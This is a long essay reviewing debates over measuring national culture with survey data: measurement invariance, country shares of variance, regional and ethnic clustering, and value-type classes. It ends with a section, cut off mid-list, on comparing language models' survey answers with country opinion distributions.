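All these comparisons assume that people in different countries understand the questions in the same way. In 2016, the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested this assumption for several WVS indices, including the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and concluded that the indices were mostly not comparable outside a few rich Western countries.

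Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, repeated the test more broadly for Welzel's newer index, which measures how much people value freedom from domination. It combines 12 questions in four groups:

- autonomy (whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience)
- choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable)
- equality (whether men should come before women in education, jobs and politics)
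- voice (whether free speech and a greater say for citizens are priorities)

Tests of this kind assume that an underlying attitude produces a person's answers:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading measures how strongly an answer depends on the attitude. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero. If a translation makes a question sound harsher, the intercept falls in the country that uses it, and two countries with identical attitudes will have different averages. Comparing averages therefore requires equal loadings and intercepts across countries, a condition called scalar invariance. The weakest condition, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions group together in every country.

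The full index failed even the weakest condition. When Sokolov divided the world into ten cultural zones, every zone had at least one question with a loading that was very low, statistically insignificant or negative. Sokolov's result is stronger evidence than Alemán and Woods's, which covered only four of these zones, three of them with a single country each. Only the three questions on choice passed the stricter conditions in all WVS countries, and that test allowed small differences between countries.

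Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already replied to Alemán and Woods that such tests apply the wrong standard. In their view, the index adds up separate achievements rather than symptoms of one attitude, much like a decathlon score, which is meaningful even if good jumpers are often poor throwers. They also argued that a pattern among country averages can be real and important even if it is absent among individuals, and that the best evidence for a measure is how well it predicts other things. By their account, their value measures explain 60 to 80% of the differences among about 100 countries in several dozen indicators of development, cultural heritage and institutional performance.

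The decathlon defence makes it harder to say what a country's score means. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, the survey methodologist Maksim Rudnev (2016) objects that a score of 0.5 could reflect tolerance of homosexuality, support for children's independence or a moderate level of both. He also doubts that prediction is enough, because a researcher looking for a variable that correlates with national income will certainly find one. Sokolov adds that Welzel and Inglehart's own theory explains democratisation through changes in what individuals want. If so, the theory needs a measure that works for individuals.

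Sokolov's most important objection is that averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone in a country shares, such as the effects of a poor translation. Suppose people in two countries are equally favourable towards something and answer on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the averages could be close to 4 and 3, a difference of a third of the scale even though the two countries agree.

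Shared errors can also inflate correlations between country averages, which weakens the argument from prediction. Sokolov could estimate this effect only for choice. The correlation between choice and willingness to fight for one's country was −0.50 before correcting for measurement error and −0.44 afterwards. The change is modest, but the bias may be worse for the three groups of questions that failed the test.

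In a later paper, *Non-invariance?* (2021), Welzel and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that the failures come largely from using scales with fixed ends. If a country's average is 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, as Pakistan's was on personal and sexual behaviour, most answers are near the bottom of the scale and have little room to vary, which affects how strongly they correlate with each other. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (2024) supports this explanation for questions about sexual emancipation, where differences in test results reflected little more than differences in how much answers varied within each country.

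In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reject several of the 2021 arguments as statistically or conceptually wrong. They give two examples in which ignoring a lack of comparability substantially distorts the conclusions. The arithmetic of scales is a good reason not to treat every failed test as proof that people misunderstood the questions, but it doesn't show that they understood them in the same way.

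Shared errors matter more for country shares than the debate about how to interpret an index, because Palikot and colleagues analysed each question separately. Researchers can't test comparability with a single question, so they have to assume it. Shared errors that are unrelated to countries' true averages inflate the between-country variance and therefore the country share. If they made up half of the between-country variance on corruption, the true share would be 9% instead of 17%. The figure for sexuality is better supported, because Sokolov found that questions about homosexuality, abortion and divorce were comparable.

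The same problem affects Schwartz's values. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers who tested the 21-item portrait questionnaire in the European Social Survey could distinguish only seven values instead of ten, and even those did not meet the condition for comparing averages. If shared errors are unrelated to the true averages here too, removing them would reduce the 2 to 12% that Fischer and Schwartz found.

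## The case for the country average

Schwartz helped to show that most of the variation in values is within countries, but he still uses country averages to study culture. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend the averages even more firmly in *On "Nationology"*. They do not dispute the finding about variance but, like Schwartz, hold that it matters little for the study of national culture.

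Arguments for the country average bear on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that researchers can measure the average precisely, that it predicts other facts about the country, and that it describes the people who live there.

### Culture outside individual minds

If culture is a set of meanings that the members of a society hold in common, low country shares are a serious problem for the idea of national culture. Schwartz responded in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014) by defining culture differently. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, quote his description of it as "a latent hypothetical construct", which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from its effects. Those effects include people's values, beliefs, practices and symbols, but they are "not culture itself".

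In this theory, culture is a system of norms that exists outside individuals and reaches them through institutions such as schools, laws and workplaces. For example, a school system that ranks its pupils exposes all of them to competition, whether or not they care about achievement. People can live under a norm without agreeing with it, so the theory doesn't require consensus.

Schwartz describes cultures using seven values, which correspond to three problems that every society faces. Autonomy of thought and autonomy of feeling are both opposed to embeddedness in the group. Egalitarianism and hierarchy are opposite ways of getting people to act responsibly towards others. Harmony and mastery are opposite approaches to the natural and social environment. Schwartz estimates a country's position on all seven values by averaging its respondents' answers.

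To justify this use of averages, he compares people to the items in an aptitude test. Luck and stray knowledge make a single item a poor measure of ability, but their effects largely cancel out over many items, so the average is a good measure. Similarly, one person's values reflect temperament, family and experience as well as the national culture, but an average over many people should mostly reflect what they have in common.

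Yamagishi (2014), in *From a Measurement Model to a Dynamic Causal Model*, prefers to compare a country to a class with one teacher. Good teaching raises every pupil's score, and therefore the class average. Pupils' scores also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with how well the teacher teaches. Similarly, a democratic legal system affects everyone who lives under it, however much they differ.

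A country can have a real influence on its people's values even when they disagree widely. Its average is still hard to interpret, because it depends on how old, educated and wealthy its people are as well as on its norms. Similarly, a school class may have a high average because its pupils were already ahead.

Schwartz later suggested measuring culture by averaging people's perceptions of their society's values as well as their own values. He made this proposal in *Societal Value Culture* (2014), his reply to Yamagishi and other commentators. If one person rates tradition 2 and another rates it 6, they may still agree about the norm because both think that most people in their country would say 5. In a dataset described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants answered 21 items from Schwartz's survey and 24 from one based on Hofstede's work, both for themselves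 and for most people in their culture. Such data could test Schwartz's theory more directly than personal values can, because the theory predicts agreement about norms and doesn't require agreement about values.

### The nation as a gravitational field

Akaliyski and colleagues argue that culture is collective by definition, so focusing on individual differences contradicts the concept. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws people into orbit around the country's central tendency. Subcultures also attract people, but remain within the national orbit. Averaging, they say, removes "random noise and arbitrary variation" and reveals the central tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation".

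They report four findings from the World Values Survey:

- Individuals' values form concentric circles around their country's centre.
- Country captures most of the variation between the averages of towns and regions.
- When various groups from five large countries are plotted together, they form a distinct cluster for each country.
- Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups add almost nothing to the variance that country already explains.

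The circles are weaker evidence than they may seem, because any bell-shaped distribution on two axes is densest at its centre and thins out in rings, whatever the country share. The rings of different countries can also overlap heavily. In the pair discussed earlier for a country share of 10%, the two countries' averages are two-thirds of a within-country standard deviation apart. If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, about 37% of each country's residents are closer to the other country's centre than to their own.

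Averaging also accounts for much of the result for towns. Suppose 10% of the variance in individual answers is between countries, 3% is between towns in the same country, and 87% is between people in the same town. If the survey covers 50 people per town, the variance between individuals contributes only 0.87/50, or 0.017, to the variance of the town averages. The country share for towns is then

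0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.017) = 68%

Country explains 10% of the variance between individuals and a larger share of the variance between town averages, even though the underlying answers are the same. If a researcher instead sorted each country's respondents into random groups of 50, country would explain even more of the variance between groups, about 85%.

If towns in the same country differed as much as countries do, the figure would be about 46%. A result well above that means a country's towns have similar averages, which is a good reason to compare countries rather than towns. The people in those towns may still disagree with each other just as much.

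Palikot and colleagues cite 36% of the variance on some matters as the highest estimate of culture's influence on individuals, and credit it to Akaliyski and colleagues and to an older work by Heine and Lehman. This is plausible for the most divisive questions, since the average for sexuality in their own study was 31%. But even if country explained 36% of the variance, 64% would remain within countries, and two randomly chosen countries would still overlap by about 69%.

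### How precisely a survey locates a country

Both defences are on firm ground in claiming that an average can be precise when individuals vary widely. The usual formula for the reliability of a country average is

reliability = k × country share / (1 + (k − 1) × country share)

where k is the number of respondents per country. Elleman, Condon and colleagues (2018), in *The personality of U.S. states*, explain that this is the Spearman–Brown formula from test design, with people in place of test items, so Schwartz's comparison with an aptitude test has an exact mathematical counterpart. The result estimates how strongly the averages would correlate with those from a new random sample of the same size. For a country share of 10% and 1,000 respondents per country, it is

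(1,000 × 0.10) / (1 + 999 × 0.10) = 100 / 100.9 = 0.99

The figure is so high because averaging divides the within-country variance by 1,000, from 0.9 to 0.0009, but leaves the between-country variance at 0.1. Averaging does not make individuals easier to predict, because the correlation between people's answers and their country's true average is the square root of the country share, however many people take part.

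| Country share | Reliability, 30 people per country | 100 people | 1,000 people | Correlation between individuals and their country's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 31% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The first row is plausible. In one of Elleman and colleagues' samples, the state an American lived in explained on average 0.3% of the variance in five broad personality traits. Yet with about 2,600 people per state, the state averages had a reliability of 0.88. To check that this was not a by-product of averaging, they reassigned the participants to states at random 1,000 times. The variance explained by state fell to zero and the reliability disappeared. So the states did differ, but knowing someone's state would have been almost no help in guessing their personality.

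On the question about homosexuality, the average from a random sample of 1,000 Americans would normally be within about 0.2 scale points of the true national average, although individual answers differ from it by about three points on average.

Reliability in this sense only concerns chance in who is sampled. It doesn't detect errors that a whole country shares, such as those from a bad translation. If such errors caused half of the between-country variance in the example above, the formula would still give 0.99.

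Agreement between different surveys is better evidence against such errors, because they use different questions and translations. Smith and Bond describe a newer measure of collectivism, based on seven items and samples from 56 countries, whose country averages correlate at 0.70 to 0.89 with those from earlier measures. The surveys sampled different kinds of people, in some cases decades apart. Researchers can therefore measure at least this dimension of country differences fairly well.

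### How much of the disagreement is noise

Calling within-country variation "noise" could suggest that it consists mainly of errors. We can't infer this from the success of averaging, because averaging cancels out both real differences and errors. The average height of 1,000 people is very precise too, even though people's heights really do differ.

Researchers can estimate the size of the errors from repeated surveys. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites an analysis of the US General Social Survey in which non-factual questions had an average reliability of 0.66 to 0.68, so about a third of the variance in the answers was error. In *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, Hout and Hastings (2016) found that only 133 of 293 items had a reliability above 0.70, and that questions about opinions were generally less reliable than questions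 about facts.

Assuming 40% error is therefore fairly generous to the noise argument. Like the similar correction for Schwartz's portrait scale, it would raise an observed country share of 10% only to about 16%, leaving 84% of the real variance within countries. Country would explain a quarter of the real variance only if two-thirds of the within-country variance were error, and half only if 89% were.

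If 89% of the variance within a country were random error, people's answers at two different times would correlate at no more than about 0.11. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans from 1990, when they were 21 on average, until their mid to late 40s. It measured the four poles of Schwartz's two axes, including openness to change and conservation. Correlations between successive waves were about 0.5 early on and later reached 0.65 for openness and 0.72 for conservation.

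These correlations probably understate how accurate the answers were, because some people's values changed between waves. But each score combines several answers, which makes it more reliable than a single question, and a lasting habit of choosing high numbers could also make people look consistent. Even if only half of the within-country variance were lasting, an observed country share of 10% would rise to no more than about 18%, so measurement error can't account for most of the disagreement within countries.

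### What country averages predict

Smith and Bond think the best reason to keep using country scores is that they predict independent statistics about countries. They cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which included 87 statistically significant country-level effects of individualism–collectivism with a mean effect size of 0.46. That mean probably overstates the typical effect because it leaves out effects that were not significant. Still, pure noise would not predict independent statistics so often. Smith and Bond also say that the scores do not predict how individuals in a country will behave.

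This evidence especially supports Schwartz's defence. If culture works through institutions, country averages should correlate with features of those institutions, and disagreement among residents matters little. The evidence also fits the gravitational account, because a strong national field should affect many aspects of a country's life. But correlations alone don't establish, for either defence, that culture causes the outcomes. Wealth might affect both values and institutions, and values and institutions might shape each other.

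Many predictions also rest on less evidence than the number of countries suggests. Neighbouring countries often share a history, a religion and a level of wealth, so they are not independent cases. If 60 countries fell into ten groups of six identical countries, a study of all 60 would have only ten distinct cases. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* reports more than 13,000 publications with "cross-national" in their titles or abstracts, and describes it as standard practice to treat each nation as a separate data point.

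In *Mind the level*, Kuppens and Pollet (2014) reanalysed a study that had found better environmental performance in older countries. After they accounted for each country's region, the estimated effect of a country's age fell by 54% and was no longer statistically significant. Predictions from value averages face the same problem, since values also cluster by region.

Some researchers now interpret country averages more cautiously. In *Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing*, Naqvi (2026) averaged survey answers in 52 countries to study how social norms relate to wellbeing. Naqvi lists low country shares among the study's limitations and offers a shared climate of norms only as an interpretation of the averages.

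### Whether the average describes people

Schwartz's defence can hold even if a country's average does not describe its people, because they can all face the same norms and respond to them differently. The gravitational picture, in which individuals orbit the national centre, suggests a closer connection between the average and the people. The average does represent them in one limited sense, because no other single number has a smaller average squared distance to their answers. But with a country share of 10%, the country average is only slightly closer to their answers than the world average is.

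Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, objects that much of the variation within countries is itself cultural. Values adapt to people's living conditions. Isolated, poor, rural subsistence communities tend to have more collectivist values, while rich, urban, commercial ones tend to be more individualist. Most countries contain both kinds of community. A farmer in a remote village and an office worker in the capital may therefore each share more values with people in similar circumstances abroad than with each other. Averaging their values would remove a real cultural difference along with the noise.

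Greenfield also predicted that national culture would weaken as urbanisation, schooling and the internet made countries more alike and inequality widened the differences within them. This was offered to explain why Hofstede could treat countries as units of consensus in 1980, while Fischer and Schwartz found little consensus in 2011. But Gerhart and Fang found that country accounted for little of the variation in Hofstede's own IBM data, so the different conclusions probably reflect the statistics researchers calculated more than historical change.

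Later evidence is also mostly against the prediction. Schwartz replied that historical data show no increase in consensus within countries, but this doesn't contradict Greenfield, who expected a decrease. Jackson and Medvedev's results are more relevant because they found that country averages moved apart, while disagreement within countries showed no general trend.

The idea that values adapt to local conditions doesn't depend on this forecast. Akaliyski and colleagues found that socio-demographic groups explain almost none of the variation in values beyond what country explains, which challenges the idea more directly. If that is right, most of the disagreement is between people in similar social positions, and reflects temperament and personal experience more than local culture. The disagreement would still be real, and the national average would describe people no better.

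Witte and colleagues (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, propose describing a culture by its distribution of answers instead of its average. They object to comparing people to test items. Test designers check that items correlate and discard those that don't, but researchers rarely check whether people in the same country have similar value profiles, and some profiles are nearly opposite. If half a country puts tradition first and stimulation last, and the other half does the reverse, the average profile places both in the middle and matches nobody.

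The objection undermines the idea that a country's average profile describes a typical resident, but not the reliability figure of 0.99, which depends on how much averages differ between countries. Two Finns can have opposite priorities while Finland's average on every value remains precise.

Witte and colleagues sort people into types using answers to the 21-item portrait scale from two rounds of the European Social Survey, with 53,441 and 38,974 respondents. For each of the ten values in Schwartz's circular model, they work out how someone who puts that value first should rank the rest. Someone who puts stimulation first should rank its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, next. Achievement and universalism follow, then power and benevolence, with tradition, conformity and security last. The researchers correlate each respondent's actual profile with all ten ideal rankings and assign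 the respondent to the one that fits best. If no correlation reaches 0.50, they leave the respondent unclassified.

Each country is then described by the percentage of its people in each group. The universalism type made up 32% of respondents in Finland but only 2% in Lithuania. The power type was rare everywhere and most common in Russia, at 1.9%. These percentages show disagreement within countries. Even in Finland, about two-thirds of respondents did not belong to the universalism type.

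The method also has weaknesses. About 30% of respondents fitted none of the ten types, ranging from 18.7% in Sweden to 54% in Israel, even though Witte and colleagues consider the 0.50 threshold for a fit lenient. An earlier study that applied the same method to two other rounds of the survey left a similar proportion unclassified. Some of these people may have unusual but coherent priorities, and others may have answered carelessly. Sorting people into types also hides differences within each type and can separate two people whose answers are nearly identical.

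Witte and colleagues also discard much of the distribution in a later step. They replace each country's percentages with ranks, so a type that includes 32% of people and one that includes 20% can both be ranked first in their countries. They then use a form of factor analysis to reduce the ranks to two dimensions, on which European countries lie close to a single line, with most former communist countries towards one end and Scandinavia at the other. The result is again a map with one point per country, which leaves out the differences among a country's people that the percentages showed.

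## Regions, ethnic groups and value types as rival units

If a country's average describes its people poorly, another grouping, such as region, might do better. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) compared World Values Survey answers from 299 regions of 28 countries in East and Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They grouped regions with similar answers, without using national borders, and then checked whether the groups matched countries.

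### Regions that group by nation

If Ghana has a national culture, its regions should resemble each other more than they resemble regions of Mali. Minkov and Hofstede tested this by averaging each region's answers to 26 questions, including some on the qualities children should learn and some based on Schwartz's work. They then grouped the regions using hierarchical cluster analysis, which starts with every region on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. They measured similarity by the correlation between two regions' average answers.

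Most regions grouped with others from their own country. In Africa, 58 of 64 regions (91%) did so. The six exceptions were three of Burkina Faso's 13 regions and three of Zambia's nine (van Pinxteren, 2019, *National Culture and Africa Revisited*).

This can happen even with a low country share. In the earlier example with towns, country explained 10% of the variance between individuals but 68% of the variance between town averages. If regions are like those towns, the profiles of two regions of the same country correlate at about 0.68 on independent questions, while those of two random people from the same country correlate at about 0.10. Regions of different countries correlate at about zero. With 26 questions, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.2 in either direction, which can easily hide a correlation of 0.10 but not one of 0.68. The same method would therefore sort these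 regions by nation fairly cleanly but fail to sort the individuals who live in them.

The choice of questions may also have helped produce the national clusters. Van Pinxteren reports that Minkov and Hofstede arrived at their 26 questions by trial and error. If they kept questions that separated nations well, the clusters are less surprising.

Regions can also cluster by nation and still have cultures of their own. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* uses answers from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions and finds that the regions differ in individualism and collectivism, much as nations do. In both cases, the differences are related to wealth. All 60 might still form a single cluster if the comparison included other countries.

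### Ethnic groups in Africa

Van Pinxteren mainly objects that governments draw regional boundaries for political reasons. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the national average, however much the groups differ. The number of regions is also somewhat arbitrary. Minkov and Hofstede had 12 for Rwanda, which is small and homogeneous, but only five for Ethiopia.

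Van Pinxteren therefore repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups, which share an ethnic identity or a home language. The data came from the 2014–15 round of Afrobarometer, a survey programme mainly about democracy and government. Van Pinxteren included only groups with at least 50 respondents and weighted the respondents so that differences in age and gender would not distort the comparison. Of the 43 questions that seemed related to culture, the analysis used the 32 that correlated at least weakly with existing country scores on three cultural dimensions.

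In the 26 sub-Saharan countries with more than one group, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with others from their own country. The results varied widely:

- In ten countries, including Liberia with 12 groups, all the groups clustered together.
- In five, including Ghana, only one or two groups were exceptions.
- In the other eleven, the groups were more divided. Uganda's 14 groups fell into nine clusters, and Zambia's four groups were all in different ones.

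Adding new countries does not explain the drop from 91% to 67%, because in the five countries that both studies covered, 87% of regions clustered by nation but only 63% of ethnolinguistic groups did. However, the studies also used different questions. Van Pinxteren's included the president's performance, whether members of parliament listen and whether the respondent owns a television. Two ethnic groups with the same values could rate a president very differently if only one of them sees the president as one of its own.

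A later study suggests that the results depend heavily on which questions are used. Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021), in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, also used Afrobarometer data and ethnolinguistic groups, but chose questions on gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners, obedience to authority and the role of religion. Only three of their 85 groups fell outside their national cluster.

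| Study | Units in Africa | Questions | Units grouped by nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minkov and Hofstede | 64 regions, 7 countries | Values | 91% |
| Van Pinxteren | 187 ethnolinguistic groups, 26 countries | Mostly politics and government | 67% |
| Minkov and colleagues | 85 ethnolinguistic groups, 25 countries | Social attitudes, authority, religion | 96% |

Minkov and colleagues required at least 100 respondents per group, which reduces sampling error and leaves out smaller groups. Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the difference, since in the example with towns it added only 0.017 to the variance of an average of 50 people, compared with a variance of 0.10 between countries. But small minorities may really differ more from the national average than large groups do, because large groups make up much of that average.

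Even in van Pinxteren's results, members of the same ethnic group in different countries seldom clustered together. Ghana's Ewe clustered with other Ghanaian groups, while Togo's Ewe clustered with groups from Togo and Benin. Nigeria's Hausa and Niger's Hausa were also in different clusters. So although ethnicity divides some African nations, an ethnic group's average answers are not reliably the same from one country to another.

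Minkov and colleagues also found that ethnic groups within a country tended to be closer to each other where GDP per person was higher (r = −0.54). They conclude that development makes nations more homogeneous, but comparing countries at a single point in time can't establish that.

In 33 countries surveyed from 2021 to 2023, most people ranked their national identity above their ethnic one or equal to it, according to Afrobarometer's *Africans struggle with interethnic trust but embrace coexistence* (2025). This does not show that people in each country share the same values, since someone can feel strongly Kenyan and still disagree with most Kenyans.

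### Telling two nations apart with many questions

Averaging over many people or combining many answers from one person makes nations easy to distinguish. If country accounts for 10% of the variance in answers to a question, the mean answers of two random countries differ by an average of 0.38 within-country standard deviations. With a gap of exactly 0.38, a guess based on one person's answer would pick the right country of the two only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

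With 50 such questions, each person's scores can be added up, with every answer scored so that the higher one is more typical of country A. The two countries' average totals are then 50 × 0.38 = 19 points apart. If people's answers to the questions are independent within each country, the standard deviation of the totals within each country is only √50, or 7.1. A cut-off halfway between the averages is 9.5 points, or 1.34 standard deviations, from each of them, and puts about 91% of people in the right country.

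If the gaps vary around an average of 0.38 and the larger ones count for more in the total, the figure rises to about 95%.

Correlated questions are less accurate for telling which country a person is from when the correlations run in the same direction as the differences between the countries. If country A is more religious than country B and all 50 questions are about religion, a devout person from B will look like someone from A on most of them. The table shows how much accuracy falls with even a weak correlation of 0.1 between every pair of questions.

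| Number of questions | Correct if independent | Correct if correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 10 | 73% | 67% |
| 50 | 91% | 71% |
| 100 | 97% | 72% |

With correlated questions, accuracy levels off at about 73%, because the later questions largely repeat the earlier ones.

People from the same country can differ almost as much as people from different countries, even when their answers are enough to identify where they're from. On the 50 independent questions, the expected squared distance is 100 between two people from the same country and about 107 between two people from different countries, so the distance itself is less than 4% greater. A random person from country A will be closer in their answers to a random person from country B than to a random compatriot about 39% of the time.

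This is possible because the total score includes only the differences that separate the two countries, while the distance between two people includes everything they disagree about. A classifier or a cluster analysis of averages can therefore identify nationality very accurately without showing that people in a nation share values.

### Occupation, wealth and generation

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, tested a much wider range of groupings. They combined 558 studies that measured four of Hofstede's dimensions: individualism, power distance, masculinity (putting competition and success above care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with unclear situations). Depending on the dimension, 16 to 21% of the variance was between countries and the rest was within them.

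These figures are similar to those from other surveys, but each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers. The 79 to 84% is therefore the variation among the averages of different samples from the same country, not disagreement between individuals.

For individuals, Hofstede himself reported that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in answers, as Taras and colleagues note. If researchers drew random samples of 100 people from populations like that, country would explain most of the variance among the sample averages:

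0.042 / (0.042 + 0.958/100) = 81%

The actual share was at most 21%, so samples from the same country must have differed far more than chance would explain. Some samples consisted of students and others of managers, and the surveys took place at different times. This is good evidence that a country's average depends heavily on who answers and when. But the studies also used several questionnaires and different methods. Taras and colleagues standardised the scores for each questionnaire, which would not remove every effect of these differences.

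Of the personal characteristics, occupation explained the most variance. Seven broad categories, from workers to top managers and students, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Occupation also explained more of the variance in individualism than country did, but less of the variance in masculinity (12.8% against 18.5%).

On masculinity, samples from the same country were more alike than samples from the same occupation. Taras and colleagues nevertheless consider occupation more meaningful than country for this value, because it had a higher F-statistic (18.3 against 6.2). The F-statistic accounts for the number of groups, and seven occupations explained more variance per category than 32 countries and regions did. This makes occupation an efficient grouping, even though the samples within each occupation were less alike.

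Education and decade of birth explained nearly as much of the variation in power distance and uncertainty avoidance as country did, while age and gender explained very little. The best divisions for individualism had only four classes, which corresponded mainly to personal and national wealth. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

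Some of the most successful groupings were groupings of countries. Economic freedom, for example, accounted for nearly half of the variance in power distance. If each country stays in one category, sorting countries into a few broad categories can't explain more variance than keeping every country separate. These groupings' advantage probably comes from countries that changed category over time, and from the list of 32, which combined some countries, such as the Arab countries, into single units.

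Surveys of individuals give less support to these rivals. Hanel and colleagues found that groups with different education or income overlapped more than countries did, and Akaliyski and colleagues found that social groups explained almost nothing beyond what country did. Occupation may still matter for work values, but sample averages can't show that people in the same occupation are more alike than people in the same country.

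### Value types

Researchers can also group people by their survey answers. *Endogenous Partitions* does this with WVS data from 81 countries, choosing groups so that members' answers are as similar as possible. Dividing a society into two or three such groups reduces differences within groups about ten times as much as dividing it by traits such as gender. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the paper evaluates the groups on the same answers it used to form them.

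Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, used a similar idea to compare countries. They were partly responding to a 2010 claim by Inglehart and Welzel that value differences between countries are far larger than those within them. Magun and Rudnev had found that, in Europe, country averages on Schwartz's values were much closer together than that claim implies.

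The researchers applied latent class analysis to 61,299 people's answers to the 21-item portrait scale in 33 countries. The method assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden classes, and it estimates each class's size, its typical answers and the probability that each person belongs to it. They added classes until another one no longer improved the fit, and ended up with six. They did not use nationality to define the classes, so they could then measure how common each class was in each country.

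| Class and its priorities | All | Finland | France | Germany | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: self-transcendence and openness | 10% | 16% | 24% | 20% | 1% |
| 2: self-transcendence and very strong conservation | 9% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| 3: very strong self-transcendence, slight conservation | 15% | 29% | 36% | 22% | 2% |
| 4: little preference for any values | 38% | 29% | 20% | 24% | 67% |
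| 5: moderate self-transcendence and conservation | 23% | 14% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 6: openness and slight self-enhancement | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

All six classes were present in every country. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* similarly finds the same value archetypes in every EU member state, but in different proportions.

Listing the share of a country's people in each class avoids inventing an average member and can show differences that an average hides. On the axis from conservation to openness, the classes' average scores range from −2.6 for class 2 to 1.5 for class 6. Weighting these scores by the shares in the table gives Finland an average of about −0.3 and Turkey about −0.4, yet 45% of Finns are in classes 1 and 3, compared with 3% of Turks. The two countries' averages do differ clearly on the other axis. A language model with the priorities of class 1 would resemble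 about a quarter of French people and almost nobody in Turkey.

The shares also show how often two people belong to the same class. Two random Germans share a class about 20% of the time, and a random German and a random French person about 21%, so sharing a nationality makes no difference here. Two random Turks share a class 52% of the time, mostly because class 4 is so large in Turkey.

Magun and colleagues turn such probabilities into an index of diversity, which is 0 if everyone belongs to one class and 1 if all classes are equally common. Germany scores about 0.96 and Turkey 0.58. The index tended to be higher in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.55 with national income per person.

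This pattern may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Members of class 4 rated all the portraits similarly and spent 63 minutes on the main survey on average, compared with 73 for class 2. Magun and colleagues suspect that many of them answered with little effort. Turkey's apparent consensus could therefore come partly from people who did not distinguish much between the portraits.

The number of classes also depends on the analysis. The published version, *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2015), has five classes in 29 countries instead of six in 33. *Schwartz values in Europe* (2014), a presentation of the five-class analysis, corrects for response styles differently, and its largest class contains only 26% of people. However, Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, found broadly the same five classes in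 the 2008, 2010 and 2012 rounds of the European Social Survey, with stable shares in each country.

In the five-class analysis, the "Growth" class combines openness with self-transcendence. Its estimated share, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, ranges from 52% in Switzerland to about 0% in Turkey. Within Belgium, an otherwise average person has a predicted 21% probability of belonging to this class with five years of education and 48% with 20 years.

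Nationality and social background explain only a small part of why people belong to different value classes. In the six-class analysis, country, age, gender, education, city residence and family background together explained at most 16% of the variance in the probability of belonging to any one class.

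## Language models placed on a map of country averages

Researchers usually give a language model survey questions and calculate which country's answers are closest to the model's. They then tend to claim that the model's values resemble those of a country such as Finland or the United States. They seldom use regions, occupations or value types as the unit of comparison.

### Comparing answer distributions

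*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, an early set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions for this purpose. Of these, 353 come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and the rest from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer before it produces one. Durmus and colleagues recorded these probabilities for a model from the AI company Anthropic. They compared them with the proportion of each country's respondents who had chosen each answer, using the formula

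similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

To find this distance, a researcher averages the two distributions, measures how far each diverges from that midpoint, averages the two results and takes the square root. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A country's score is its mean similarity over all questions.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The language of the questions made little difference. When the questions were in Russian, the answers still resembled American and Canadian ones more than Russian ones. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, similarly found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the question,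 but that this variation didn't preserve the differences between countries.

Comparing distributions also shows when a model puts too much probability on one answer. In one question, people chose whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was far even from the Americans, who were among the people it resembled most overall.

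### From ten answers to a point on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The study, later updated, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). The procedure has five steps:

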